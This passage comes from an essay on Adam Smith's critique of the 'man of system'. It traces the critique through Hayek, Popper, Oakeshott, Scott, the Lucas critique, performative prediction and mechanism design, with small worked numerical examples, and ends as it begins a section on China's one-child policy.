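They also leave out reforms that nearly everybody opposes at first and later approves, such as the union of Scotland with England in 1707. In a letter of 1760 to the printer William Strahan, Smith wrote that the union had done Scotland "infinite good", although it had at first hurt every order of men there, and he did not blame the Scots for cursing it at the time. In *The Wealth of Nations* he says that it delivered ordinary Scots from an oppressive aristocracy. Scotland's parliament voted for the union, so it was not the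 act of a single arrogant prince, but it passed before people were willing to bear it.

### Smith and Burke on tradition

Smith and Burke agreed about reform in practice more than in principle. In 1773 Burke steered a law through the Commons that reduced the subsidies on grain exports without abolishing them. Smith criticised it in 1776 and then, in 1778, added the comparison with Solon's laws. Frazer thinks this is a sign that Burke was a model for the prudent statesman of 1790. He also repeats a story that Burke, reproached for not repealing the subsidies, answered that philosophers may draw their diagrams with geometrical accuracy but an engineer must allow for friction. The two men differed over the authority of the past. As Rasmussen says, Smith did not presume that a tradition was wise because it was old. He respected old arrangements because people were attached to them and sudden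 change hurts people. Burke thought that long use was itself a reason to trust an institution, and in his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) he praised the English for treating their liberties as "an entailed inheritance". An entail is a legal device that prevents heirs from selling or dividing an estate. Smith thought entails completely absurd in his own time, because they let the fancy of men "who died perhaps five hundred years ago" restrain the living.

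## Is the planner's mistake about knowledge, motives or respect?

Smith makes several objections to the man of system, and later readers have usually treated them as one. To tell them apart, suppose a government decides which crop every farm in the country should grow.

The plan may fail because the ministry lacks knowledge, as when the farmers obey willingly but nobody in the capital knows which fields flood in spring. It may fail because of the farmers' motives, as when the ministry chooses well for every field but the farmers dislike the crop and spend their time on something else. Or the plan may succeed and still show a lack of respect. If the ministry knows every field and gets an excellent harvest by frightening the farmers into working hard, it has still acted as if their own views on how to farm and live counted for nothing. A planner who can answer one of these objections may not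 be able to answer the others.

### Motives

The chessboard passage is mainly about motives. Smith predicts disorder when laws push people against their own principles of motion. This prediction counts against a complete plan only if the plan will oppose a great many people and the trouble they cause will outweigh whatever the plan achieves.

A planner can defeat this argument by choosing measures that people already want. He can also change what they want by persuading or paying them, since a farmer who dislikes flax may grow it for a good enough price. If only a few people object, or object mildly, the plan may still be worthwhile. So the argument counts against some plans much more than others, depending on how people respond. Economists later tried to model those responses mathematically.

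The planner in this argument need not be short of information. He may have heard every objection and ignored it.

### Respect

A separate objection is that the man of system makes his own judgment the moral standard. It assumes that nobody's private judgment has that authority over everyone else, and that a reformer owes some accommodation to fellow citizens who disagree with him. If he forces the whole plan on them, he wrongs them, even if the plan works.

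Part of this charge is that the reformer is conceited, because he fancies himself "the only wise and worthy man in the commonwealth". That part would fail if he really were. But Smith also complains that he expects other people to adapt to him without adapting to them, and superior wisdom does not obviously entitle anyone to that. Smith praises Solon for giving the Athenians the laws they could bear, even though Solon may well have known the best ones.

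Someone who thinks that only happiness matters will reject the argument from respect, and can quote Smith, who wrote that governments have value only so far as they make their people happy. Smith could answer that this is a test for constitutions, and that an impartial spectator judging the reformer also looks at his motives and at how he treats people.

Consent is a better reply to the argument. If the citizens vote for the plan, the planner no longer imposes his own judgment on them, although he may still impose the majority's judgment on the rest. A reformer who only stops injuries can also reply that when he frees a slave, he enforces a rule against harming people that the slave owner already expects others to follow towards himself.

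### Knowledge in *The Wealth of Nations*

Smith makes his argument about knowledge in a chapter on import restrictions. Every individual, he writes, "can, in his local situation, judge much better than any statesman or lawgiver" how to employ his capital. A merchant in the home trade, for example, knows the people he trusts with his goods and the laws under which he can sue them if they cheat him. An Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon, and wine and fruit back, will often bring part of the cargo through Amsterdam. He pays to load and unload it twice because he is uneasy when he cannot see his property.

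Smith goes further when he says that no human wisdom could suffice for directing private industry, a remark that Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 155* (2011) reprints. He adds that a sovereign who tried would expose himself to "innumerable delusions".

The argument is that the best use of a piece of capital depends on local details. The owner knows these details or can find them out, but no statesman could learn enough of them for a whole country. The owner also has a reason to use what he knows, because he keeps the profit. The argument depends on this premise about motives, because a manager who knows everything about his workshop but does not care about the result may do worse than a well-informed official.

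Much of Smith's case against protection does not depend on the lawgiver's ignorance. He argues that protecting a home product is useless if it is as cheap as the foreign one and generally harmful if it is more expensive. He says that good grapes will grow in Scotland under glass, but that the wine would cost about thirty times as much as foreign wine of the same quality. A statesman could know this, and the argument against protecting Scottish wine would still hold.

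Smith also combines his objections. In the same paragraph as the remark about local situation, he says that the power to direct people's capital would be most dangerous in the hands of a man with "folly and presumption enough to fancy himself fit to exercise it". In 1790 he accuses the man of system of the same conceit, again using the word "fancy".

But Smith does not use the argument about knowledge in the chessboard passage. He comes nearest to it in Part VI one chapter earlier, where he remarks that every man is "fitter and abler to take care of himself than of any other person". Modern readers often supply the argument themselves. In Knowledge Problem's *The Continuing Relevance of Adam Smith's "Man of System"*, the economist Lynne Kiesling writes that the passage "points to a particular type of knowledge problem", because the man of system cannot know the wants, needs and social setting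 behind each person's choices. She also finds a defence of moral autonomy in it. The website Libertarianism.org introduces its extract, *The Man of System*, as being about "spontaneous order versus planned economy". Kiesling's inference is reasonable, since a planner who wanted his laws to agree with people's motives would have to find out what those motives were. But Smith says only that the pieces move themselves, not that nobody could discover how they move.

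### Hayek's argument of 1945

The modern form of the argument comes from Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist who opposed socialism for much of his career. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, begins by asking what problem an economic system has to solve. If one mind knew everyone's preferences, all the available resources and every method of production, the problem would be one of pure logic. Suppose one factory would give up three tons of coal for another ton of steel, while a second would give up a ton of steel for one ton of coal. Both would gain if the first gave the second two tons of coal for a ton of steel. Resources are in their best use when no such exchange remains, so that all users would trade any two things at the same rate, called the marginal rate of substitution.

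Hayek says that no society faces this problem, because no single mind ever has all the data. Many people each hold a few of the facts, and their beliefs often contradict one another. The real problem is how to use knowledge that nobody has in full.

Hayek therefore thinks the dispute is about whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should make their own plans and adjust them to one another. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether an economy should have planning, because every owner who decides what to do with his resources is planning.

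Some knowledge suits a central authority. Hayek granted that a committee of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose the experts. But people also use knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as where a machine is standing idle or which surplus stock could fill a gap in supplies. A shipper makes his living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek thought people looked down on this sort of knowledge, although it is as useful to society as knowing a better technique.

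Local knowledge matters so much because circumstances keep changing. If they stayed the same, a planner could draw up a good plan once and keep to it. But a factory manager has to struggle constantly to keep costs from rising, and goods arrive steadily only because one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver. Planners overlook this because they work with totals, which change much less than the details do.

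The most original part of Hayek's essay is his argument that reporting the details to the planners would not solve the problem. Reports to a central office have to take the form of statistics, which count things that differ in place or quality as if they were the same. A good decision may depend on those differences, so the central office would not get the information it needed even if everyone reported honestly. It would have to leave the decision to the "man on the spot".

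But the man on the spot does not know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thinks he can learn as much as he needs from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises. People who use tin start to use less of it, and some switch to substitutes, whose price then rises too, so the people who use those also cut back. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, and hardly any of them know, or need to know, why tin has become scarce. Hayek compares the price system to a set of dials that an engineer watches. He does not claim that the adjustments are ever perfect.

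Smith did not treat prices as a way for people who each know one corner of an economy to share that knowledge and coordinate their decisions. The historian of economics Ross Emmett, commenting on Econlib, says that Smith did not have our notion of how the price system coordinates choices. This is a little unfair, because Smith explains in Book I of *The Wealth of Nations* how a high price draws labour and capital into a trade.

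### What would defeat Hayek's argument?

Hayek admits that a single mind with all the data could in principle find the same solution as the market. His argument would fail against a planner who could collect the facts and act on them in time, which is why some people now wonder whether AI could do so. The argument is also weak when a plan needs few facts. For example, a government can choose which side of the road people drive on without knowing anything about the drivers.

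The economist Joseph Schumpeter raised a more technical objection. He argued that when consumers value consumer goods, they also value the machines and materials used to make them, so a planner who knew what consumers wanted could work out the rest. Hayek replied that the value of a machine depends on supply as well as demand, so the planner would also need to know all the conditions of supply. Schumpeter had assumed this knowledge instead of showing how anyone could get it.

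Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, had a better answer in the 1930s. He proposed that a planning board set prices by trial and error, raising them where there were shortages and lowering them where goods piled up, while the managers of state firms followed fixed rules. The board would then not need to know what the managers knew. Hayek objected in 1940 that the board would change prices too slowly and would have to set one price for goods that differed in quality or location. He also doubted that anyone could tell whether a manager was producing as cheaply as possible if no rival was free to undercut him. These are serious practical objections, but Lange had shown that the need for prices does not by itself settle who should own the factories.

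### Hayek's use of the chessboard

Hayek does not mention the man of system in the 1945 essay, but he used the chessboard passage as the epigraph to *Cosmos and Taxis* (1973), the second chapter of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, his three-volume work on the legal basis of a free society. The chapter distinguishes two kinds of order. A *taxis* is an order that somebody makes, such as an army drawn up for battle. A *kosmos*, or spontaneous order, forms without anyone designing it. In society, this happens when many people follow certain rules of conduct and each responds to his own circumstances. Hayek also gives the example of a crystal, which a chemist cannot build by placing each atom but can produce by creating the conditions in which the atoms arrange themselves.

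In a note, Hayek says that Smith's passage contains three of his own basic ideas. These are the contrast between a spontaneous order and a deliberate arrangement, the difference between imposed rules that agree with people's own rules and those that conflict with them, and the picture of society as a game that goes smoothly when the imposed rules and people's own agree. Hayek does not mention knowledge in the note. He argues separately in the chapter that a spontaneous order can use what all its members know "without this knowledge ever being concentrated in a single mind".

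Hayek also changed the passage by leaving out the words in which Smith calls the man of system conceited, describes his love for the beauty of his plan, and mentions the great interests and strong prejudices that oppose him. He ended the quotation before the paragraph on arrogance. The remaining text describes how order arises but no longer portrays a vain man. Hayek also dated the passage to 1759, a common mistake.

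He read "principles of motion" as rules, but Smith's phrase includes things that are not rules, such as a nobleman's pride in his order. Smith also does not describe a spontaneous order here, since even the society he imagines going well has a legislature.

### Levy's objection

The political theorist Jacob Levy says that the passage concerns "constitutional reform, privilege, and politics, not economics at all". In a paper that the economist Emily Skarbek discusses on Econlib, he notes that people have often read it as a criticism of central planning and treated it as an appendix to *The Wealth of Nations*. He thinks the man of system resembles the legislator whom the French political philosopher Montesquieu criticised in 1748 for wanting the same weights, laws and religion everywhere. Levy sees the bodies between the individual and the state, such as towns, churches and noble estates, as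 a support for liberal government, although many of them rest on hierarchy and privilege.

Levy is right about the subject of the passage, and his reading gives the privileges proper weight. Modern admirers tend to ignore the privileges because few of these readers want to defend noble estates or chartered guilds.

Skarbek accepts this reading but denies that it counts against Hayek. Hayek quoted the passage in a chapter about the difference between evolved law and law made by a legislature, so he too was writing about constitutions. She adds that his followers may still compare the man of system with a central planner, because changing a country's constitution also changes how its economy works. Emmett says that a historian asks whether the text could have meant this in Smith's own time, while anyone else is free to use the argument for present purposes.

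The argument about motives carries over to economic planning, because a weaver whom the state orders into a steelworks has a principle of motion of his own, as much as a nobleman does. The argument about respect carries over too. But the argument that planners cannot know enough has to come from *The Wealth of Nations* or from Hayek.

Hayek's distinction between grown and designed orders has its own problems. In Cato Unbound's *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work* (2009), Timothy Sandefur, a lawyer, asks what Hayek's followers would do about a walled community that refuses to let its members leave. Competition between communities works only if people can move from one to another. But anyone who insists on a right to leave relies on a universal principle of justice, and Sandefur thinks that such principles do not arise spontaneously. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* makes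 a similar point about the American Constitution. Its framers designed it but drew on centuries of common law, so it looks constructed up close and spontaneous from further away.

Sandefur also notes that Hayek ended up proposing an ideal constitution himself. Its upper chamber sounds like something a man of system would think of. Members would serve for fifteen years, and citizens would vote for them only once, at the age of forty-five.

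Hayek can answer that he never objected to designing rules. In *Cosmos and Taxis* he says that we can alter some of the rules people follow, and so influence the general character of an order but not its details. This reply is consistent, but it makes his objection depend mostly on whether a plan sets general rules or assigns each person a place, and much less on whether somebody designed it. On Smith's test, even a plan of general rules would be arrogant if its author imposed all of it at once on people who did not want it.

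### Popper, Oakeshott and Scott

Three other twentieth-century writers developed parts of the argument. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, compared the utopian engineer, who tries to rebuild everything to match a blueprint of the ideal society, with the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the worst evils and fights them one at a time through single institutions such as unemployment insurance. Popper's argument is mostly about knowledge, but he is concerned with what planners don't know about the effects of their plans, and Hayek with what they don't know about resources. A government that changes one thing can see what went wrong and correct it, but if it changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change did the damage.

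Popper adds an argument about power. Rebuilding a whole society takes many years and hurts many people, so its leaders come under pressure to silence complaints, which are their best evidence of mistakes. He also accuses utopians of wanting to reshape people to fit the new society, which is close to Smith's charge of arrogance. Like Smith, he traces the attraction of these plans partly to a love of beauty.

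Some evils, such as slavery in a sugar colony, are hard to remove piece by piece. Popper allowed for a similar case, in which a tyranny made peaceful reform impossible. He thought violence against it justifiable if the only aim was to establish a democracy in which people could reform without violence. Smith never stated an exception so clearly.

In "Rationalism in Politics" (1947), the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott attacked what he called rationalism. He distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use and which people learn by working alongside someone who has it. A cookery book contains technical knowledge, but nobody becomes a good cook just by reading one. A rationalist thinks that only technical knowledge counts as knowledge, so he supposes that he can replace a country's political habits with a doctrine.

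Oakeshott's argument belongs with the argument about knowledge. If he is right, giving planners more facts would not be enough, because nobody could write down all that a planner would need to know. Smith had a similar idea about morals. In the chapter before the one on the man of system, he says that duties can conflict and that no precise rules can settle every such conflict, because the differences between situations are real but "often altogether undefinable". Oakeshott applied his criticism to Hayek too, remarking that a plan to resist all planning may be better than its opposite, but "belongs to the same style of politics".

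James C. Scott, an American political scientist, wrote *Seeing Like a State* (1998) about large schemes to improve human life that ended badly. He thought the worst disasters happened when four things came together:

- The state simplifies nature and society so that officials can record and measure them, for example by giving people fixed surnames or mapping every plot of land.
- Its leaders believe in what Scott calls "high modernism", an excessive confidence that science can redesign society.
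- The state is authoritarian enough to use its full power.
- Society is too weak to resist.

Scott develops the argument about knowledge when he says that such schemes override *metis*, his Greek term for the practical skill of people who know a place well. He also says that high modernists mistook a plan's neat appearance for good order, much as Smith's watch-lover cares about the perfection of the watch. But in the chessboard passage Smith treats people's opposition as a cause of disorder, while Scott treats their ability to oppose a scheme as their protection against it. Smith is closer to Scott when he says that the stubbornness of the orders within a state holds back innovation.

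Scott did not intend his book as a case for free markets. He said that large-scale capitalism also makes things uniform, because it needs standard goods that buyers can compare. Emmett suggests, without developing the point, that Smith's warning could even apply, in the manner of Scott, to Hayek. This leads to a serious criticism of Hayek's claim that statistics fail planners because they ignore differences that matter, since prices ignore differences too. The price of timber, for example, does not record what the forest meant to the villagers who gathered firewood there.

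Hayek's best reply is that a person who sees a price still uses what he knows of his own circumstances and makes his own decision, whereas an official uses statistics to decide for other people. This is a good defence of prices between a buyer and a seller who both know their business, but it does not help the villagers, who are neither buying nor selling.

Other kinds of knowledge also have no price. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) applies Hayek's argument to software companies. A developer may know that a program keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, while a manager may know who the users are and why this could harm them. Neither sees the whole problem, and no price combines what they know. So the fact that relevant knowledge is spread among many people does not show that a market will use it.

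The constitutional reformer in Smith's passage is usually in this position, because he needs to know which changes people will bear. He can learn this from assemblies, petitions and open refusal, provided he has left people able to refuse. Joseph II could not have learned from any price that his burial order would offend grieving families, and he found out only when the public grew angry.

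## What happens to a plan when people respond to it?

Smith thought a law works badly when it pushes people against their own "principle of motion", but did not say how badly, or whether more force would help. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate answers to both questions in one simple case.

Suppose a farmer would plant p acres of flax if left alone, and a planner orders him to plant t acres. The farmer dislikes departing from his own preference, and he also dislikes the penalty for missing the target. Both costs grow with the square of the distance, and c stands for the strength of enforcement. He therefore plants the number of acres, x, that minimises

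(x − p)² + c(x − t)².

The solution is x = (p + ct)/(1 + c), a weighted average of the two wishes, with weight 1 on the farmer's and c on the planner's. At that point the farmer's total loss, or burden, is (p − t)² · c/(1 + c). If he prefers 2 acres and the planner orders 10, the results are as follows.

| Enforcement (c) | Acres planted (x) | Loss from departing from his preference | Penalty | Total burden |
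|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| 9 | 9.2 | 51.84 | 5.76 | 57.6 |

Tripling enforcement from 1 to 3 gains the planner two acres, but tripling it again gains only 1.2, and no amount of enforcement gets him all ten. As enforcement rises, the farmer gives in and pays a smaller penalty, but his total burden grows. An official who looked only at the fines would think the plan was becoming easier to live with.

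If p equals t, the burden is zero however strict the enforcement, which is Smith's case of two principles that coincide. But the match has to hold for each person. Suppose one farmer prefers to plant 2 acres, another prefers 18, and the planner orders both to plant 10. The order equals their average preference, but at c = 1 each farmer bears a burden of 32. A planner who knew only the average would wrongly expect the burden to be zero.

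The model leaves out a good deal. For example, it treats p as fixed, though persuasion might move it towards the target and resentment might move it away. Even so, a planner who knew p and c could forecast exactly what the farmer would do. People's responses alone do not defeat his plan, but he has to find out what people want, and the obvious way is to study what they have done so far.

### Why past behaviour can mislead a planner

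Suppose the planner's records show that the farmer planted 6 acres every year under the order. If the planner concludes that the farmer likes to plant 6 and abolishes the order, the farmer will plant 2.

The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made a general argument of this kind against the statistical models that governments used to choose economic policies. The equations in these models summarise people's decisions about how much to spend, invest or produce. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend partly on policy. A change of policy will therefore change the equations that the government used to forecast its effects.

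Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. Economists had noticed that output tended to be higher and unemployment lower when prices rose quickly, and many thought a government could achieve lasting prosperity by accepting lasting inflation. Lucas imagined sellers who each see the price in their own market but not the general level of prices. When a seller's price goes up, customers may want more of his product, or all prices may be rising. He should produce more in the first case but has no reason to in the second. He cannot tell which is happening, so he produces a little more. Total output therefore rises above normal only when inflation is higher than sellers expected.

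Suppose, with invented numbers, that inflation averages 2 per cent and that each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a per cent. In a year of 4 per cent inflation, output is 1 per cent above normal. An economist who finds this relation in the records forecasts that a steady 6 per cent inflation will keep output 2 per cent above normal. But once sellers expect 6 per cent, it no longer surprises them, and output returns to normal while the inflation remains. The effect of unexpected inflation may also shrink. If the new policy makes inflation more erratic, sellers learn that a higher price usually reflects general inflation rather than greater demand for their goods, and they respond to it less.

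The sellers in this story want the same thing throughout. Smith's phrase "principle of motion" can cover both what a person wants and how he acts on it, but Lucas's argument depends on distinguishing the two, because people with the same aims act differently when their expectations change.

The standard forecast can also underestimate a policy's effect. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit would encourage firms to buy equipment, assuming that firms would regard the credit as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. A firm that expects the credit to end has a strong reason to buy while it lasts. On his assumptions, the effect on the amount of equipment firms want is about four and a half times the standard forecast. His critique shows that such forecasts are unreliable, but it does not show that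 policies fail.

People can also respond to a plan before it takes effect. In September 2022 the British prime minister, Liz Truss, and her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without saying how they would pay for them. Investors sold government bonds at once, and the government abandoned most of the cuts within weeks. In Economics Observatory's *Principles of motion*, Paul Sagar uses the episode to illustrate Smith's chessboard and calls Truss "a woman of system". She later said the plan was right but she had carried it out too fast, and Sagar counts this against her. Smith might have had some sympathy with her defence, since he thought the pace of a reform mattered a great deal. But investors were worried about the borrowing, and slower tax cuts would have needed a good deal of it too.

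Lucas accepted that the existing models made good short-term forecasts. He also thought economists could estimate how people would respond to a policy if the government followed a stable rule that everybody understood. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence". Smith's humane reformer also explains himself to people, but to persuade them, while Lucas wants openness because it makes their behaviour easier to predict.

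Many Keynesian economists accepted the logic but doubted that it explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. They tried to measure how much people's behaviour had shifted when policies changed. If the shifts are small, an old model may still be good enough to use. But a planner who wants to replace a whole system of government has less reason to expect small shifts than one who adjusts a tax rate.

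The man of system cannot escape the problem just by building a model in which everything changes over time. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, points out that the models Lucas criticised were already of this kind. In the 1970s, engineers and economists were asking whether the mathematics used to guide aircraft could also be used to control inflation. But people may change their behaviour when their opinion of a policymaker changes, whereas an aircraft does not respond to its pilot in this way.

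### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

People respond to forecasts as well as to policies. A bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge him a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic service that reports an empty road sends drivers there, and they fill it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A planner's forecasts are nearly always performative, since he makes them in order to act on them.

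In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will always come true if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the proof with a drawing in their survey *Performative Prediction*. The forecast runs along the bottom edge of a square, the outcome runs up the side, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that point comes true. Perdomo (2025) reports in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that Simon said he had learned of the problem from Hayek.

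The proof does not show how to find the forecast that comes true. The usual method, which machine-learning engineers call retraining, is to publish a forecast, observe the outcome, and use that outcome as the next forecast. Suppose the outcome is 10 + εθ, where θ is the forecast and ε is the strength of its influence. If ε is 0.5 and the first forecast is 0, the first four outcomes are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and later ones approach 20, the forecast that comes true. If ε is 1.2, the outcomes are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.68, and they keep growing. The only forecast that would come true is −50, and retraining moves away from it. A negative ε describes a self-defeating forecast, as in the traffic example. At −0.5 the outcomes swing above and below 6.67 and close in on it, but at −1.2 the swings keep getting wider.

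Perdomo and colleagues proved that, in general, retraining converges on a single stable rule if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift when the forecasting rule changes by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss, which measures the forecaster's error. The least amount by which the loss curves upwards is γ, and the most that its slope can change when the rule or the data change by one unit is β. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. When the loss is the squared error, as in the example above, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1.

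If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who keeps copying the last outcome will alternate between forecasting 1 and 0 forever and always be wrong. Sudden jumps like this are common in practice, as when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

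*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that almost as soon as the influence passes the threshold, finding even an approximately stable rule is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, and computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists for that. Anyone can solve the equation by hand when the rule is a single number, as in the example above, but the problem becomes hard when a rule has many parts and each affects the outcomes that the others have to predict. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reports that the strength of the influence also determines whether a forecaster can attach valid margins of error to his predictions.

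Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, found that a forecaster can stop the runaway by penalising large forecasts. With a penalty of 1 in his formula, the case of ε = 1.2 settles at a forecast of 12.5, but people respond to that forecast by producing an outcome of 25, twice what was predicted. Hardt also showed that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. In the runaway example, the forecasts rose from 0 to 10 and then to 22, and dividing the second increase by the first gives 1.2. A planner could use the same calculation to learn how strongly people react to a plan, but it fails if their reactions change over time, and Lucas gave reasons to expect that they will.

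The most general result so far allows the forecaster to choose at random. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) consider any method of updating a forecasting rule whose average error, over time, comes close to that of the best single rule in hindsight. They proved that a forecaster who picks at random among the rules this method has produced will be stable, meaning that no single rule would have done better on the same data, however people respond. In the jumping example, he could switch at random between a forecast just below a half and one just above it. The outcomes would be 1 and 0 equally often, so no fixed forecast would have fitted them better, though he would still be wrong by about a half every time.

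Even an accurate forecast may be a bad one to publish. Suppose that depositors will certainly run on a bank if an official forecasts a run, will certainly stay calm if he forecasts calm, and will run with a probability of a half if he gives even odds. All three forecasts would be accurate, but only the forecast of calm is good for the depositors. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can almost always find forecasts that match the outcomes they cause, but that some of these explain none of the variation in outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which a forecaster fits his forecasts to the world as it is, from steering, in which he changes the world to make it easier to predict. They compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because the data that a stable forecast produces never contradict it. So a planner whose forecasts keep coming true may have pushed people into behaving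 as he expected without understanding them.

### Rules that people want to follow

A planner can also try to make people's own aims lead to his goal. In the flax example, planting 6 acres instead of 2 costs the farmer 16, and the penalty under the order brings his total cost to 32. If the planner offered him slightly more than 16 to plant 6 acres, he would do it willingly.

But the planner would have to know that the farmer prefers 2 acres. If the farmer claimed to prefer none, he could demand 36. The planner needs a rule under which the farmer does best by being honest. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. Myerson (2007) traces the field to Hayek's 1945 essay on scattered knowledge in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. Leonid Hurwicz studied the problem mathematically. In 1972 he asked why people would report their information truthfully,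 and he called a rule "incentive compatible" if honesty and obedience are in everyone's interest.

A second-price auction is a simple example. Three people want a painting that is worth 10 to Ann, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cara. They hand in sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the painting is worth to them, Ann wins, pays 7 and gains 3. She would still pay 7 if she bid 8 or 20, and if she bid 6 she would lose the painting to Ben. Ben could win by bidding 11, but he would pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. Nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others bid, because a person's bid decides whether he wins but not what he pays. The painting goes to the person who values it most, and the auctioneer doesn't need to know anyone's valuation beforehand.

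The auction has weaknesses. If Ben agrees to stay away in return for a share of the gain, Ann pays only 4. And Cara may bid 4 because she is poor, not because she cares less about the painting.

Designing a rule for a single buyer and a single seller is harder. In Myerson's example, an object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only his own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. Suppose the object is worth nothing to the seller and the buyer is honest. If the seller is honest too, the price will be 10 or 50, so he expects to gain 30. If he says 80, he will make no sale half the time and get 90 the other half, so he expects 45. He will lie, and so will a buyer who values the object at 100. The mediator can make honesty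 the better choice only by sometimes blocking a sale that would benefit both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this difficulty is general. They assume that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere within some range, and that the ranges overlap. No way of bargaining can then meet all of these conditions:

- Each person does best by being honest if the other is honest.
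- Neither person, knowing his own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Nobody outside the bargain pays a subsidy.

Although the first condition is about honesty, the theorem also covers ordinary haggling. Any outcome that people reach by bluffing sensibly could also come from a mediator who asked for their true values and bluffed for them.

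If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an outsider would have to add at least 16.67 on average to make every worthwhile sale happen. Without a subsidy, the best rule allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. For example, a seller who values a bicycle at 40 won't sell it to a buyer who values it at 60. Only nine in sixteen worthwhile sales take place under this rule, but they are the most valuable ones, so the traders still get about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

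A large market does much better. Satterthwaite and Williams (2002), in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, ranked trading rules by how quickly the loss shrinks as the number of traders grows. With many traders, the loss almost vanishes. The theorem therefore matters most where the people involved are few and hard to replace, as when a government needs a particular field for a road. Many of Smith's political bargains, such as those between a king and a province, are like this.

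A planner can also get round the theorem by removing people's right to refuse. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier scheme, by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, that makes every worthwhile trade happen without a subsidy. Some people would expect to lose by taking part, so they might have to be forced to.

Myerson's lecture shows how ugly such compulsion can be. A project costs 100 and earns 240 if it succeeds. Its chance of success is a half if the manager works diligently and a quarter if he abuses his position, which is worth 30 to him. If he has no wealth to lose, society must pay him 120 for success to keep him honest, and it then loses 40 on average. If society instead paid him nothing and threatened to punish failure with something he dreaded as much as losing 120, he would work diligently and society would gain 20 on average. But no one would freely accept such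 a job, so the state would have to draft him. Myerson calls this "a terrible solution" and suggests that Soviet industrialisation may have required either a privileged class of managers or forced labour.

Mechanism design therefore answers much of Smith's point about resistance. A well-made rule creates, by design, the case in which the legislature and the people push in the same direction. Mechanism design also answers part of Hayek's argument, because the auctioneer doesn't need to know what the painting is worth to anyone.

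Mechanism design does not answer Smith's complaint that the man of system makes his own judgment the standard of right and wrong. The mathematics starts from a goal and looks for rules that achieve it, and it works equally well whoever chose the goal. The requirement that nobody should expect to lose by taking part is the nearest thing in the theory to respect for participants. But the theory does not specify what people should be entitled to if they refuse, and a government can make almost any scheme look voluntary by fining those who stay out. Myerson also assumes that the mediator is trustworthy, though he discusses governments that are not.

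A clever man of system could meet every condition of the theory by paying the farmers so well that they all gladly planted ten acres of flax, without ever asking them whether the country should grow flax. Whether that wrongs them probably depends on how free they were to refuse and on who paid. If the money came from taxes on people who had no say in the plan, he would have made the farmers content by shifting the burden to those taxpayers.

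## What happened when governments redesigned societies from above?

The flax model shows why a planner might meet resistance, but not what has happened in real countries. Smith predicted that where a legislature pushes people against their own principles of motion, society will go on "miserably". Three governments pushed hard enough to test this. China limited most couples to one child, Tanzania moved millions of farmers into villages, and French armies abolished feudal dues and guilds in parts of Germany. Critics of planning chose the Chinese and Tanzanian schemes as examples because those schemes went badly, so the harm they did proves little about planning in general. The German reforms are a harder test for Smith, because some economists think they made those areas richer.

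### China's one-child policy

Song Jian was a Soviet-trained missile scientist who specialised in cybernetics, the study of how to control machine systems. His patron, Qian Xuesen, was Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, according to an article in *Science* reproduced in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, traces Song's move from defence research into population policy between 1978 and 1980. Smith had complained of statesmen who treated people as the material of "a sort of political mechanics", and Song applied the mathematics of real machines to population.

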